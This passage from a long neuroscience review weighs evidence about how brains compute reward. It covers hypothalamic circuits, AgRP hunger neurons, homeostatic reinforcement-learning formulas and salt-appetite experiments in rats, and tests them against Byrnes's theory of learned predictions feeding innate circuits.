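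| Silenced GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus for half a second after the third lick | Often stopped licking at once |

In the last row, the target is GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. O'Connor and colleagues sampled 36 of these neurons and found that 28 received inhibition from the accumbens. Silencing such neurons had the same effect as exciting the axon endings of the accumbens shell.

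This can't be the only route. Baldo points out that blocking glutamate receptors inside the hypothalamus also prevents shell-driven feeding, so some route must include a glutamate synapse. *The Melanin-Concentrating Hormone as an Integrative Peptide Driving Motivated Behaviors* describes a candidate, a group of glutamate neurons at the front of the lateral hypothalamus that receive dense input from the shell and project towards the back. Another route goes through the pallidum. If the pallidum only inhibits the hypothalamus, destroying the pallidum should make feeding easier, but Urstadt and Stanley report that it stops shell-driven feeding, which conflicts with Swanson's arithmetic. They note that some pallidal neurons may release acetylcholine instead of GABA, which might explain the result, but the question remains open.

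The pathway controls eating from one lick to the next, but it is unclear whether it carries a learned prediction. The distraction in O'Connor's experiment was unexpected, and a mouse can be startled without having learned anything. The most relevant evidence comes from earlier recordings that O'Connor and colleagues cite, in which shell neurons shifted to firing more when rats met a food they had learned to dislike, but those recordings did not show which of the neurons project to the hypothalamus.

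It is also unclear whether the signal affects reward, since an animal can stop eating without finding anything unpleasant. How hard it will work for food is a better guide, but the findings conflict. Kelley reports that inhibiting the shell did not make rats press a lever more persistently as food required more presses, whereas Urstadt and Stanley cite experiments in which it did increase work for food. Kelley's interpretation was that the shell acts as a "sentinel" through which the cortex can interrupt a meal when something new or dangerous appears. A stop signal would be enough for that, and it would be much simpler than the scorecard Byrnes proposes.

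Byrnes's circuit also needs each axon to signal the same thing in every situation, because the genome can't rewire the receiving end when the animal's surroundings change. Some results in Urstadt and Stanley's review seem to conflict with this. Blocking glutamate at the front of the shell makes rats eat, and blocking it at the back makes them avoid things. But in a dark, quiet, familiar cage, blocking it anywhere except the rearmost tenth produces approach and eating, while in a bright, noisy, unfamiliar cage, blocking it anywhere except the front tenth produces avoidance. Much of the shell can therefore produce either response, depending on the surroundings. Byrnes could answer that each spot contains neurons of both kinds, and that the surroundings determine which kind the drug affects more. This may well be right, since O'Connor and colleagues note that the fearful response requires two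 types of dopamine receptor and the feeding response only one.

Signals also travel upwards. *The nucleus accumbens shell*, a 2024 review, describes fibres from the lateral hypothalamus that mostly contact the shell's D1 neurons, the same type that projects back down. Information about hunger can therefore change the shell's output before that output reaches any fixed rule. If a food cue becomes more attractive when an animal is hungry, the change could be in the prediction p rather than in the rule g that combines p with the body's needs.

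### From the central amygdala to freezing

Fear is a clearer case. A rat that has learned that a tone precedes a shock freezes when it hears the tone. *Freeze for action* reviews older experiments in which stimulating the central nucleus of the amygdala caused freezing, a slower heartbeat and wider pupils, and lesions there abolished fear reactions. Axons from this nucleus to the lateral hypothalamus produce bodily arousal; those to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, can slow the heart; and those to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region, produce behaviour such as freezing. Freezing depends on the ventrolateral part of the periaqueductal gray, since lesions there disrupt it and lesions higher up in the same structure do not.

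Tovote and colleagues (2016) worked out the steps in between by controlling neurons with light, recording their activity, and tracing their connections. Neurons in the central amygdala inhibit local GABA neurons in the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray. These GABA neurons normally inhibit a set of excitatory neurons. Once released from that inhibition, the excitatory neurons drive cells in the medulla that connect to the motor system, and the animal freezes. The forebrain again acts by disinhibition, but here the inhibitory neurons it suppresses are in the midbrain instead of the pallidum.

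*Integration of Descending Command Systems for the Generation of Context-Specific Locomotor Behaviors* describes separate routes for learned and innate threats. Signals from cues that an animal has learned to fear go through the central amygdala to the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray. Signals from smells that frighten it without training go through a different part of the amygdala, then the hypothalamus, then the upper periaqueductal gray.

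This matches a visceral prediction well, since the tone's meaning is learned and the freezing circuit is innate. It supports the first half of the proposal, that learned predictions reach hardwired circuits in a form those circuits can use. But freezing doesn't show the second half, that the hardwired circuit turns the prediction into reward or punishment. The tone might be punishing only because the critic has learned to expect pain.

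Byrnes expects the central amygdala to contain dozens of small regions, each with its own innate target and training signal, which is a much finer division than anyone has yet found. He cites Lischinsky and colleagues (2023), who studied only two groups of amygdala neurons. The groups have different embryonic origins, respond in different circumstances and connect to different cells. *Top-down regulation of motivated behaviors via lateral septum sub-circuits* (2022) similarly argues that the lateral septum, which passes cortical signals to the hypothalamus and midbrain, has parallel channels rather than blending all its inputs.

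The larger-scale anatomy can be interpreted either way. Heimer and colleagues (2008) described the fibres leaving the shell and the neighbouring amygdala as loosely bundled, with countless contacts all along their course, and found it very hard to imagine how such fibres could organise behaviour. Byrnes thinks hundreds of tiny cell groups with hundreds of targets would produce exactly this sort of tangle, but a diffuse signal sent to everything at once would also produce it.

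### Direct connections from the prefrontal cortex

Some cortical axons bypass the striatum and amygdala. *Topological atlas of the hypothalamus in adult rhesus monkey* describes earlier tracing in which two prefrontal areas, the anterior cingulate and the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, had the strongest connections with the hypothalamus and the only ones that ran in both directions. The evidence in people comes mostly from scans. *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025) used a very strong scanner to measure brain activity at rest, and found that activity in the front of the hypothalamus correlated with activity in prefrontal cortex, cingulate and insula. This correlation doesn't establish a direct connection, or which region influences the other.

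These axons are awkward for Byrnes, who argues that a hardwired circuit can't directly use what the cortex has learned. He answers that certain output neurons deep in the cortex are themselves trained like Thought Assessors. This is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any descending axon could then count as part of the scorecard. The prefrontal axons may also help regulate the body ahead of need, a function that other researchers associate with some areas of the network in the 2025 scans. A prediction can raise the heart rate before a race, for example, without adding to reward.

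### What reaches the dopamine neurons

The hypothalamus can issue rewards only if its signals reach the dopamine neurons. Researchers trace the inputs to a chosen neuron with a modified rabies virus that crosses one synapse backwards and stops, so it marks the cells that directly contact that neuron. Watabe-Uchida and colleagues (2012) used this virus in mice to map inputs to dopamine neurons from across the brain. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area received strong excitatory input from the lateral hypothalamus, while those in the substantia nigra, the other main cluster, received more input from areas concerned with touch and movement.

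The link Byrnes needs therefore exists, but a learned prediction can also reach dopamine neurons without passing through the hypothalamus. Menegas, Bergan and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass*, found dense clusters of input from the ventral striatum to most groups of dopamine neurons. We would expect this direct route if the striatum supplied value and some other region supplied reward.

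Byrnes's circuit is a set of loops in which each predictor gets its own correction, often through dopamine neurons, from the circuit it informs, so dopamine neurons that serve different predictors should have different inputs. Menegas and colleagues also compared dopamine neurons projecting to parts of the striatum, the cortex, the amygdala and elsewhere, and found that most of them had similar inputs, which fits his circuit less well. The clear exception was the group projecting to the back of the striatum, which received little input from the ventral striatum.

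Later mapping work qualifies this. *Modified viral-genetic mapping reveals local and global connectivity relationships* (2022) reviews evidence that subtypes of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area have differently weighted inputs, and *Transsynaptic viral tools in neural circuit analysis*, a review from July 2026, also stresses that inputs vary with the target. Rabies maps show where inputs come from but not what they signal, so two groups of neurons could receive different signals from the same region. On balance, these maps are compatible with tailored corrections but give little evidence for hundreds of them.

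Dopamine neurons also influence one another. *Motor-to-Limbic Design of Direct Synaptic Communication between Dopamine Neurons in the Midbrain*, from April 2026, reports sparse connections from dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra to those in the ventral tegmental area that project to the accumbens. Tracing showed none in the opposite direction. Some of the apparent reward signal in the accumbens may therefore reflect activity in the movement system's dopamine neurons.

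One way to look for where reward is computed is to record from the inputs to dopamine neurons. Tian and colleagues (2016) did this in mice during conditioning tasks, using rabies virus to identify neurons that directly contact dopamine neurons. They found information about both received and predicted reward spread over several brain areas, and many single neurons carried a mixture of the two. If the brain followed the textbook equation literally, some of these inputs would carry the reward received and others the reward predicted.

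This makes it much harder to separate the two accounts of reward from the activity of upstream neurons. An input neuron may fire both when a mouse smells an odour that predicts water and when it gets the water. It would fire the same way whether it was part of a circuit that computes reward from a prediction or was adding a value estimate to an ordinary sensory reward, as a step in computing the prediction error.

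### When the hypothalamus itself learns

The most serious difficulty comes from Sharpe and colleagues (2017), who studied GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus of rats, the same broad type that the shell inhibits in mice. They silenced these neurons only while a cue for food was present. The rats became worse at learning that the cue predicted food, although they ate the food normally. In rats that had already learned this, the same silencing reduced how much they looked for food in response to the cue. Silencing only the neurons' endings in the ventral tegmental area made rats learn more about the cues. One explanation is that these endings normally carry a prediction of food to the dopamine system, and without it the food remains surprising.

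Sharpe and colleagues concluded that these neurons store information about cues and pass it on. Byrnes's scheme assigns that job to the striatum and amygdala and treats the hypothalamus as innate. Urstadt and Stanley cite much older recordings in which lateral hypothalamic neurons responded to cues, changing their firing at the sight of food. Those responses could be copies of predictions learned elsewhere, but storing cue information would require learning in the hypothalamus itself.

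Byrnes could argue that the silencing experiments don't show that the hypothalamus stores what the rat learns, either. In his circuit, a predictor's output passes through the hypothalamus and returns to the predictor as its training signal. Silencing the hypothalamus during the cue would break this loop and prevent the rat from learning, even if learning changes no synapses in the hypothalamus. The shell's many connections to these GABA neurons make this explanation plausible. Since those connections are inhibitory, a food cue would have to excite the neurons by reducing the shell's activity, or by some other route.

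He could also reclassify the neurons as part of the Learning Subsystem. That subsystem is defined by function, not location, so a few neurons that learn in the hypothalamus would not be a contradiction. But if a region is reclassified whenever someone finds learning in it, no experiment could show that the Steering Subsystem learns.

A weaker version of the theory would allow experience to adjust the strength of innate connections without changing what they mean. *The Integrated Function of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Energy Homeostasis* (2025) describes how, when mice have too little food or a high-fat diet, the shell's synapses onto hypothalamic GABA neurons are lastingly weakened and the mice eat for longer. Weakening this brake on eating is compatible with a largely fixed circuit, but learning that a particular cue means food would not be if that learning happens in the hypothalamus.

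An experiment could separate these possibilities by preventing synapses in the lateral hypothalamus from changing while leaving its neurons able to fire. If rats still learned about the cue, the hypothalamus would be relaying a prediction stored elsewhere. If they did not, some of the predictions used to compute reward would come from the hypothalamus itself. Reward could still depend on predictions, but the innate rule would not be cleanly separate from what the animal had learned.

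## Hunger and thirst neurons that respond before anything is swallowed

Recordings from AgRP neurons in hungry mice give more direct evidence that expectations reach the hypothalamus. These neurons, named after the agouti-related peptide they release, lie in the arcuate nucleus at the base of the hypothalamus and become more active when the body is short of energy. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and switching them off makes a hungry one eat less. Nearby POMC neurons have roughly the opposite effect.

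In 2015, three groups recorded AgRP neurons in awake mice, and all three found that the neurons' activity could fall before a mouse had eaten anything. Until then, most physiologists had treated these neurons as sensors of signals in the blood. Ghrelin, a hormone from the empty stomach, excites them, and leptin, a hormone from fat, inhibits them. On that view, a meal should reduce their activity slowly, as the body absorbs nutrients.

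### Most of the fall comes before the first bite

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave AgRP neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, then measured the combined glow through an optical fibre (fibre photometry). When mice that had fasted overnight got a pellet of chow, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes, and about two-thirds of that fall came in the first 20 seconds. On average, 96% of the fall happened before the mouse's first bite, which they timed approximately from video. Chow had almost no effect on the signal in mice that weren't hungry.

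They then varied what the fasted mice could see, smell and reach.

| What the mouse encountered | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|
| Rubber stopper the size of a pellet | +5% after 5 minutes |
| Chow | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not eat | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter hidden under the cage, smell only | −12% after 1 minute, gone by 8 minutes |

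Taking the chow away after two minutes made activity rise again, but much more slowly than it had fallen. The time constant (the time for about two-thirds of the change) was 258 seconds for the rise, compared with 15 seconds for the fall. Mice that had been able to eat for half an hour showed a smaller rebound.

Smell alone had a small and brief effect, so a simple reflex to the smell of food would not explain this pattern. Chow presented after peanut butter did not lower the neurons' activity further, but peanut butter presented after chow did. This would make sense if the neurons' activity depends on the best meal the animal expects.

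Photometry adds up the activity of many cells, so it can hide differences between them. Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues instead recorded electrical spikes from single neurons (*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, 2015). They held a hungry mouse's head still, placed a spout in front of its mouth, and waited some minutes before letting it lick liquid food from it. Of 22 AgRP neurons, 7 fired less once the spout was in place but before any food came, and 1 fired more. In the first five minutes of feeding, 14 fired less and 5 fired more. One neuron's firing dropped when the spout arrived, partly recovered while the mouse waited, then dropped again and stayed low once the mouse could eat.

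The firing rate also fell only partway. Between 15 and 45 minutes into the meal, the neurons still averaged about 5.9 spikes a second, compared with 1.4 in mice that had eaten freely overnight. The signal therefore seems to combine an expectation of food with a measure of what the body still lacks.

### How much of the response is learned

If the fall in activity were only a fixed reaction to the smell of fat, a reward based on it would be observation-based. Chen and colleagues report that chow lowered activity on the first trial, but this is weak evidence that the response is innate, because laboratory mice grow up on chow. Chocolate, which these mice had never encountered, also lowered activity on the first trial, so part of the response must be innate or carry over from other foods. But the response also sped up with experience, from a time constant of 40 seconds on the first trial to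 17 on the fourth.

The spout provides stronger evidence of learning. Mice have no innate reason to expect food from a tube, and Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues had trained them for several days to drink from it. The smell of earlier meals on the spout could still explain some of the fall. Learning probably contributes to it, but these experiments don't show how much.

Thirst neurons provide weaker evidence. Many of them are in the subfornical organ, which lacks the usual barrier between blood and brain. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, review how this organ and a nearby one detect a rise in the blood's salt concentration and produce thirst. Zimmerman and colleagues (2016) recorded thirst neurons in the subfornical organ of mice. Drinking quietened the neurons before the water could dilute the blood, and eating excited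 them before the food could concentrate it. The neurons combined signals from the mouth with information about the blood. According to the review *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, this would explain why people drink with meals, why a drink relieves thirst so quickly, and why cooling the mouth helps.

The neurons' early response predicts how the blood will soon change, but the mouse already has food or water in its mouth when the response occurs. The response to cold and wetness on the tongue could be innate, in which case the prediction would not have to be learned.

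### Relief as a reward

The connection with reward comes from the finding that AgRP activity is unpleasant. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley and colleagues found that mice avoided activation of these neurons and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Mice also learned to avoid cues paired with activation of thirst neurons. Imaging in the same study showed that AgRP activity fell rapidly in response to food cues, as in the other recordings.

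They concluded that animals learn to seek food and water partly because eating and drinking reduce these unpleasant signals. If the sight of food also reduces them, it might reinforce whatever the mouse has just done before the mouse eats anything. In Byrnes's terms, a prediction of food would lower an innate signal of need, and a fixed rule would turn that decrease into reward.

This argument combines two separate results: artificially silencing AgRP neurons teaches mice to prefer things, and food cues naturally reduce these neurons' activity. But the natural fall might be too small or brief to teach anything. To find out, researchers had to block the fall without otherwise changing what the mouse saw or ate, which required knowing how the signal reached the neurons.

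Garfield, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons*, traced the fall in AgRP activity to input from neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus that carry the leptin receptor. In brain slices, these neurons inhibited all 31 of the AgRP neurons tested but only 4 of 45 POMC neurons. In hungry mice, they became active when the mouse detected a pellet, and more so for a larger pellet or a piece of chocolate. Exciting their axon endings with light cut night-time eating by about 88%. Their activity faded before a mouse finished eating, but AgRP activity stayed low, so other inputs must also be involved.

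Berrios and colleagues (2021) found an earlier step in this pathway: glutamate neurons in the lateral hypothalamus excite the inhibitory neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which then quieten the AgRP neurons. Interfering with this pathway reduced the effect of food cues on AgRP neurons and made mice much worse at learning a task in which a cue signalled that food was available. The mice learned the same task normally with water as the reward, so the interference had not simply damaged their memory, attention or movement.

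In Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover how hunger boosts learning about food in mice* (2021), Bradford Lowell, a senior member of the team, suggests that eating and drinking are learned ways of quietening these neurons and the bad feelings that come with them. He also thinks dieting is hard because the unpleasant feeling persists.

Berrios's result could also arise because a mouse whose AgRP activity stays high keeps searching when it should approach the food, and so learns the task badly for reasons unrelated to reward. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, provide evidence that this isn't the full explanation. They silenced AgRP neurons while mice were in a particular setting without food, and the mice later ate more there. Because no food was present during the learning, a failure to switch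 from searching to eating can't explain it. But the mice may have eaten more because the place had become a signal to eat, not because they found it rewarding.

It is also unclear where the expectation of food comes from. The accumbens shell sends axons to the lateral hypothalamus, so a prediction learned in the striatum could in principle travel along them. None of these experiments shows that it does, and the expectation might partly come from learning in the hypothalamus itself, as Sharpe's experiments suggested.

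The inputs to AgRP neurons can carry information about the body's state as well as an expectation. *Leptin-sensitive hypothalamic Lepr+/Glp1r+ neurons limit hyperphagia and weight gain in diet-induced obesity*, from October 2026, estimates that one class of neuron supplies about 80% of the inhibitory input that AgRP neurons receive from cells with leptin receptors. These neurons are found in both the arcuate nucleus and the dorsomedial hypothalamus, and they also have receptors for the gut hormone GLP-1. Because they respond to leptin, they can reflect the body's fat stores. Similarly, Garfield and colleagues found that the dorsomedial neurons responded less to chow when a mouse was well fed. The prediction p and the body state b in g(p, b) therefore seem to start combining before they reach the AgRP neurons.

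### Reward as progress towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already proposed a reward function that depends on bodily need. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, they treat the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates, such as energy, water or temperature. Drive is the distance between this point and the body's set point. In symbols,

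D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the current level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n are constants that shape the curve. With m = n = 2 this is ordinary distance. Reward is the fall in drive that an outcome K produces:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal maximising this reward over time also keeps its body as stable as possible, if it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an animal would have no reason to eat today if it could reach the same state tomorrow.

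There is a practical difficulty, because digestion takes time. If reward had to wait for nutrients to reach the blood, it would come long after the actions that earned it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace K with K̂, an estimate based on how the food or drink tastes and feels in the mouth:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The estimate K̂ is the prediction p, the current state H is b, and the formula is the fixed rule g. But if evolution has fixed how much energy a sweet taste stands for, K̂ can't change with learning, and the reward is observation-based.

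Suppose energy is the only dimension, its set point is 10, and n = 4 and m = 2, so drive is the square of the shortfall. A mouse at 8 has a drive of 4. It tastes something that usually adds 1 unit of energy, so its forecast energy is 9, its forecast drive is 1, and the reward is 3. If the mouse had started at 9, the same mouthful would have brought a reward of only 1. If the food contains saccharin instead of sugar and the mouse hasn't learned the difference, a mouse at 8 still gets a reward of 3, but its energy stays at 8.

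Chen's recordings suggest extending the forecast from the taste of food to the sight of it. Suppose AgRP activity follows the forecast drive, D(H + K̂), and any fall in it is rewarding. A hungry mouse that sees food but is only 80% sure of getting it has a K̂ of 0.8.

| What happens | Forecast energy | Forecast drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food in sight | 8 | 4 | – |
| Food appears | 8.8 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
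| The mouse eats it | 9 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Or someone takes it away | 8 | 4 | −2.56 |

If the mouse eats, the total reward is still 3, but most of it comes earlier. If someone removes the food, the total is zero. Predictions then help an animal learn sooner which cues matter, without giving it a net reward for pursuing food it never gets. This may be enough to explain Berrios's results, since mice without the early fall in hunger-neuron activity learned poorly.

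But these rewards cancel just as the changes in value did in the lemonade daydream, so this kind of prediction-based reward is hard to distinguish from value.

They would not cancel if reward depended on how unpleasant hunger is at each moment instead of how much it changes. Suppose the mouse sees the food for three time steps before someone removes it. Its drive is 1.44 instead of 4 at each step, which spares it 7.68 units of unpleasantness in total. Expecting food would then be rewarding overall even if no food ever came. Betley's silencing experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because silencing the neurons both lowers their activity and keeps it low.

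In Chen's mice, hunger neuron activity falls within seconds, close to whatever the mouse was doing when it found the food. It takes minutes to rise again, by which time the mouse may be grooming or exploring. If learning responds mainly to fast changes, the cue could gain more credit from the fall than it loses from the rise, but nobody seems to have tested this. The brief effect of hidden peanut butter suggests that smell alone can't keep hunger down for long, which may be related to why imagining a meal isn't satisfying.

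### A forecast without a reward

The cue-driven fall might instead prepare the body and behaviour for a meal without supplying any reward. The brain makes a similar forecast when it controls vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two circuits that adjust vasopressin release when a mouse eats or drinks, before any change is detectable in the blood. This lets the kidneys respond early, and the adjustment doesn't need to feel good or teach the mouse anything.

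AgRP neurons could work similarly. Garfield and colleagues suggest that the early fall in their activity might predict fullness, which would prepare the gut and prevent overeating, or might switch a mouse from looking for food to eating it. Chen and colleagues favour the second idea, since hungry mice search widely and need to stop once they have found food. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* supports a role in controlling meals. The early fall predicts how many calories a mouse will eat, taste causes further brief dips, and blocking those dips delays the end of the meal.

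Another finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that mice eat to get relief. Mice eat voraciously when experimenters keep AgRP neurons switched on with light, even though eating can't bring much relief because the light keeps driving the neurons. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), experimenters stimulated AgRP neurons before mice had access to food and stopped when the food arrived. The mice came to prefer foods that followed the stimulation, and after a single trial they overate a food paired with it. These results suggest another explanation, that hunger makes food more attractive and that this effect outlasts the neural activity that caused it. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (August 2025) also links AgRP activity to greater consumption of rewarding foods when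 mice are short of energy.

These results weaken the claim that animals eat mainly for relief, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that relief helps animals learn where food is. An innate tendency to eat when hungry could keep a mouse eating without relief while its AgRP neurons are stimulated, and a sudden fall in AgRP activity could still teach an ordinary mouse which cues lead to food. Garfield and colleagues point out that their hypotheses are compatible, so the same fall could reduce the search for food, prepare the gut and act as a teaching signal.

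The forecast reading probably explains part of why AgRP activity falls, but it doesn't account for what Betley, Berrios and Reed found about learning. Their results make it likely that a fall in AgRP activity can reinforce behaviour, and fairly likely that an expected meal reinforces it this way. The experiments don't show that the fall enters the reward term itself. The steps from need to dopamine are still unclear, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a 2023 review, says it remains difficult to explain how thirst makes water rewarding or produces a dopamine signal. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* suggests another possibility, that the body's needs change how much weight the brain gives to values it has already learned.

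The mice in these experiments had usually eaten the food while hungry before, so its cues could have acquired ordinary learned value. A harder test would use a cue for something the animal had never needed, such as salt for a rat that has always had enough.

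## Salt-deprived rats that seek a cue they had learned to avoid

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so experimenters can give them a need for salt that they have never had before. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, first taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever was followed by a mouthful of disgusting brine, then gave them this need. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it. They had never tasted the brine while short of salt and had always found it disgusting, so a value learned from past rewards would have kept them away.

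### What the rats did

Twelve rats took part in the behavioural tests. A lever slid out of the wall while a sound played. Eight seconds later, as the lever slid back, a thin tube squirted a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The tube was needed because rats usually refuse to drink brine this strong. A second lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers did not affect what the rats got.

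After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete salt, and deoxycorticosterone, which mimics a hormone the body releases when short of sodium.

The next day, the rats saw the levers again, but no liquid came. The first time the salt lever appeared, they approached, sniffed and grasped it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, over 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good.

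Robinson and Berridge squirted the brine again only after this test. The rats now mostly reacted as if they liked it, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive.

*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005) found a similar change. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When they could later choose between the compartments with no drinks present, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water one. When the two groups switched conditions, their preferences also switched.

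### What happened in the brain

Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they have been active, in 21 other rats split among four conditions. The combination of salt need and the salt lever raised Fos in the front part of the accumbens shell by 1,700% compared with normal rats, and in the ventral tegmental area by more than 450%. Salt need alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. These percentages are imprecise because the groups were so small. An apparent tripling in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant. Fos builds up too slowly to distinguish a reward signal from a value signal, or either from the excitement of chasing a lever.

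An earlier experiment avoids the last problem by using tones as cues, which a rat can't chase or nibble. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes recordings from the ventral pallidum, downstream of the accumbens. In normal rats, the neurons fired strongly to the tone for sugar but not to the tone for salt. Once the rats needed salt, but before they had tasted it again, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone.

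The dopamine response to salt itself also changes with need. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fired less than usual when normal rats tasted salt. In sodium-depleted rats, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation of sodium appetite* that once depleted rats had taken in enough salt, their dopamine responses dropped sharply, just before their behaviour changed.

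A fixed rule that combines taste with bodily need could explain those responses, because the salt was already on the tongue, but not the rats' first approach to the lever, when they had no salt to taste. For that approach, the brain had to combine the new need with a learned expectation of salt.

### Thirsty rats that don't favour sugar water

Rats do not always make such connections. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes contrasts the salt result with experiments by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain so the rats could learn nothing new from using them. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

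Other rats first had some sessions in which they occasionally received sugar water and pellets without having to do anything. Those that had been thirsty in these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while those that had been hungry showed no preference. The rats apparently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it was especially good then. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

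An early study by Balleine suggests why the salt rats didn't need it. After pressing a lever for food, a rat had to walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Rats trained hungry and tested full still pressed the lever often but did not open the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. In both groups, pressing reflected the old need and flap-opening reflected the new one.

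The smell of food behind the flap could explain this, but Byrnes reports that a more systematic study in 1995 found the same pattern. Incentive learning had only a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results, and a larger effect on actions further from the food. In the salt experiment, the brine arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, with no walk or second action in between.

### Adjusting a stored value

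Zhang and colleagues wanted a formula that would let a cue's attraction change with the body without any new learning. They call this attraction incentive salience, or "wanting", and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the taste itself. Their formula starts with the ordinary learned value of a cue and adds a factor κ (kappa) for the state of the body:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward that the animal has learned to associate with the cue, r̃ is that reward adjusted for the body's present state, and the last term is the usual discounted value of what comes next. When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary value. Greater need raises κ above 1, and having had enough lowers it towards 0. The adjustment takes one of two forms:

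- multiplying: r̃ = κrₜ
- adding: r̃ = rₜ + log κ

Multiplying a learned value by κ works when something good becomes better, such as food during hunger. It can't explain the salt rats, because a negative value multiplied by a positive κ stays negative. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the learned value of a lever that signals strong salt approaches −1.3, and κ rises as high as 5. Multiplying them gives −6.5, so a rat in need of salt would avoid the lever even more. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, to the learned value gives +0.3, so the rat approaches the lever.

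A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference. Suppose three brines, from mildest to strongest, have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest brine the most preferred, whereas adding 4 would make all three attractive while keeping the mildest the most preferred.

In this model, κ changes how the brain uses the stored value but not the value itself, so when the need passes and κ returns to 1, the lever should be as repulsive as before. When Robinson and Berridge tested the rats after their sodium balance had recovered, the lever was less attractive but only partly repulsive again. This is weak evidence against the model, since the rats had by then tasted the brine while they needed it and could have learned something good about it.

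A bigger gap in the formula is that a cue's stored value doesn't identify what the cue predicts. Each appetite needs its own κ, because otherwise a need for salt would make every disliked cue more attractive. But a cue for brine and a cue for something bitter can both have a value of −1.3, so the brain must also know that the lever predicts salt to apply the right κ.

### Predicting the taste as well as its value

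In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that the κ formula describes the change in behaviour but does not explain how the brain produces it. Berridge had helped to write the earlier model that the formula comes from.

"Pavlovian" here means that the outcome follows the cue whatever the animal does, as with the squirt of brine. Researchers had often assumed that this kind of learning is model-free and stores only values. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must also have learned what the lever predicted, a salty taste, separately from how bad it was. They could then work out the value of that taste for a body short of salt. For an outcome that follows at once, this is

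V(s, m) = Σ T(s′|s) r(s′, m)

where m is the state of the body, T is the learned chance that outcome s′ follows cue s, and r(s′, m) is how good that outcome would be in that bodily state. The lever raises the predicted chance of a salty taste, and the injections change r.

The rats could learn T during training, but the source of r is harder to explain. Model-based planners usually take an outcome's value from memory, and the rats had only bad memories of strong salt. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree of possible futures, and say the tree would somehow have to grow a new leaf for "nice saltiness". They admit that nobody had yet proposed a full algorithm for this.

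They suggest a simple mechanism based on Pavlov's idea that a cue partly activates the brain's sensory response to the thing it predicts. The lever would make the brain respond a little as if salt were on the tongue, and the parts of the brain that make salt pleasant during a shortage could then react to that response. A 1982 study suggests that much of this process happens below the cortex, since rats without a neocortex still changed their response to learned salt cues when they needed salt.

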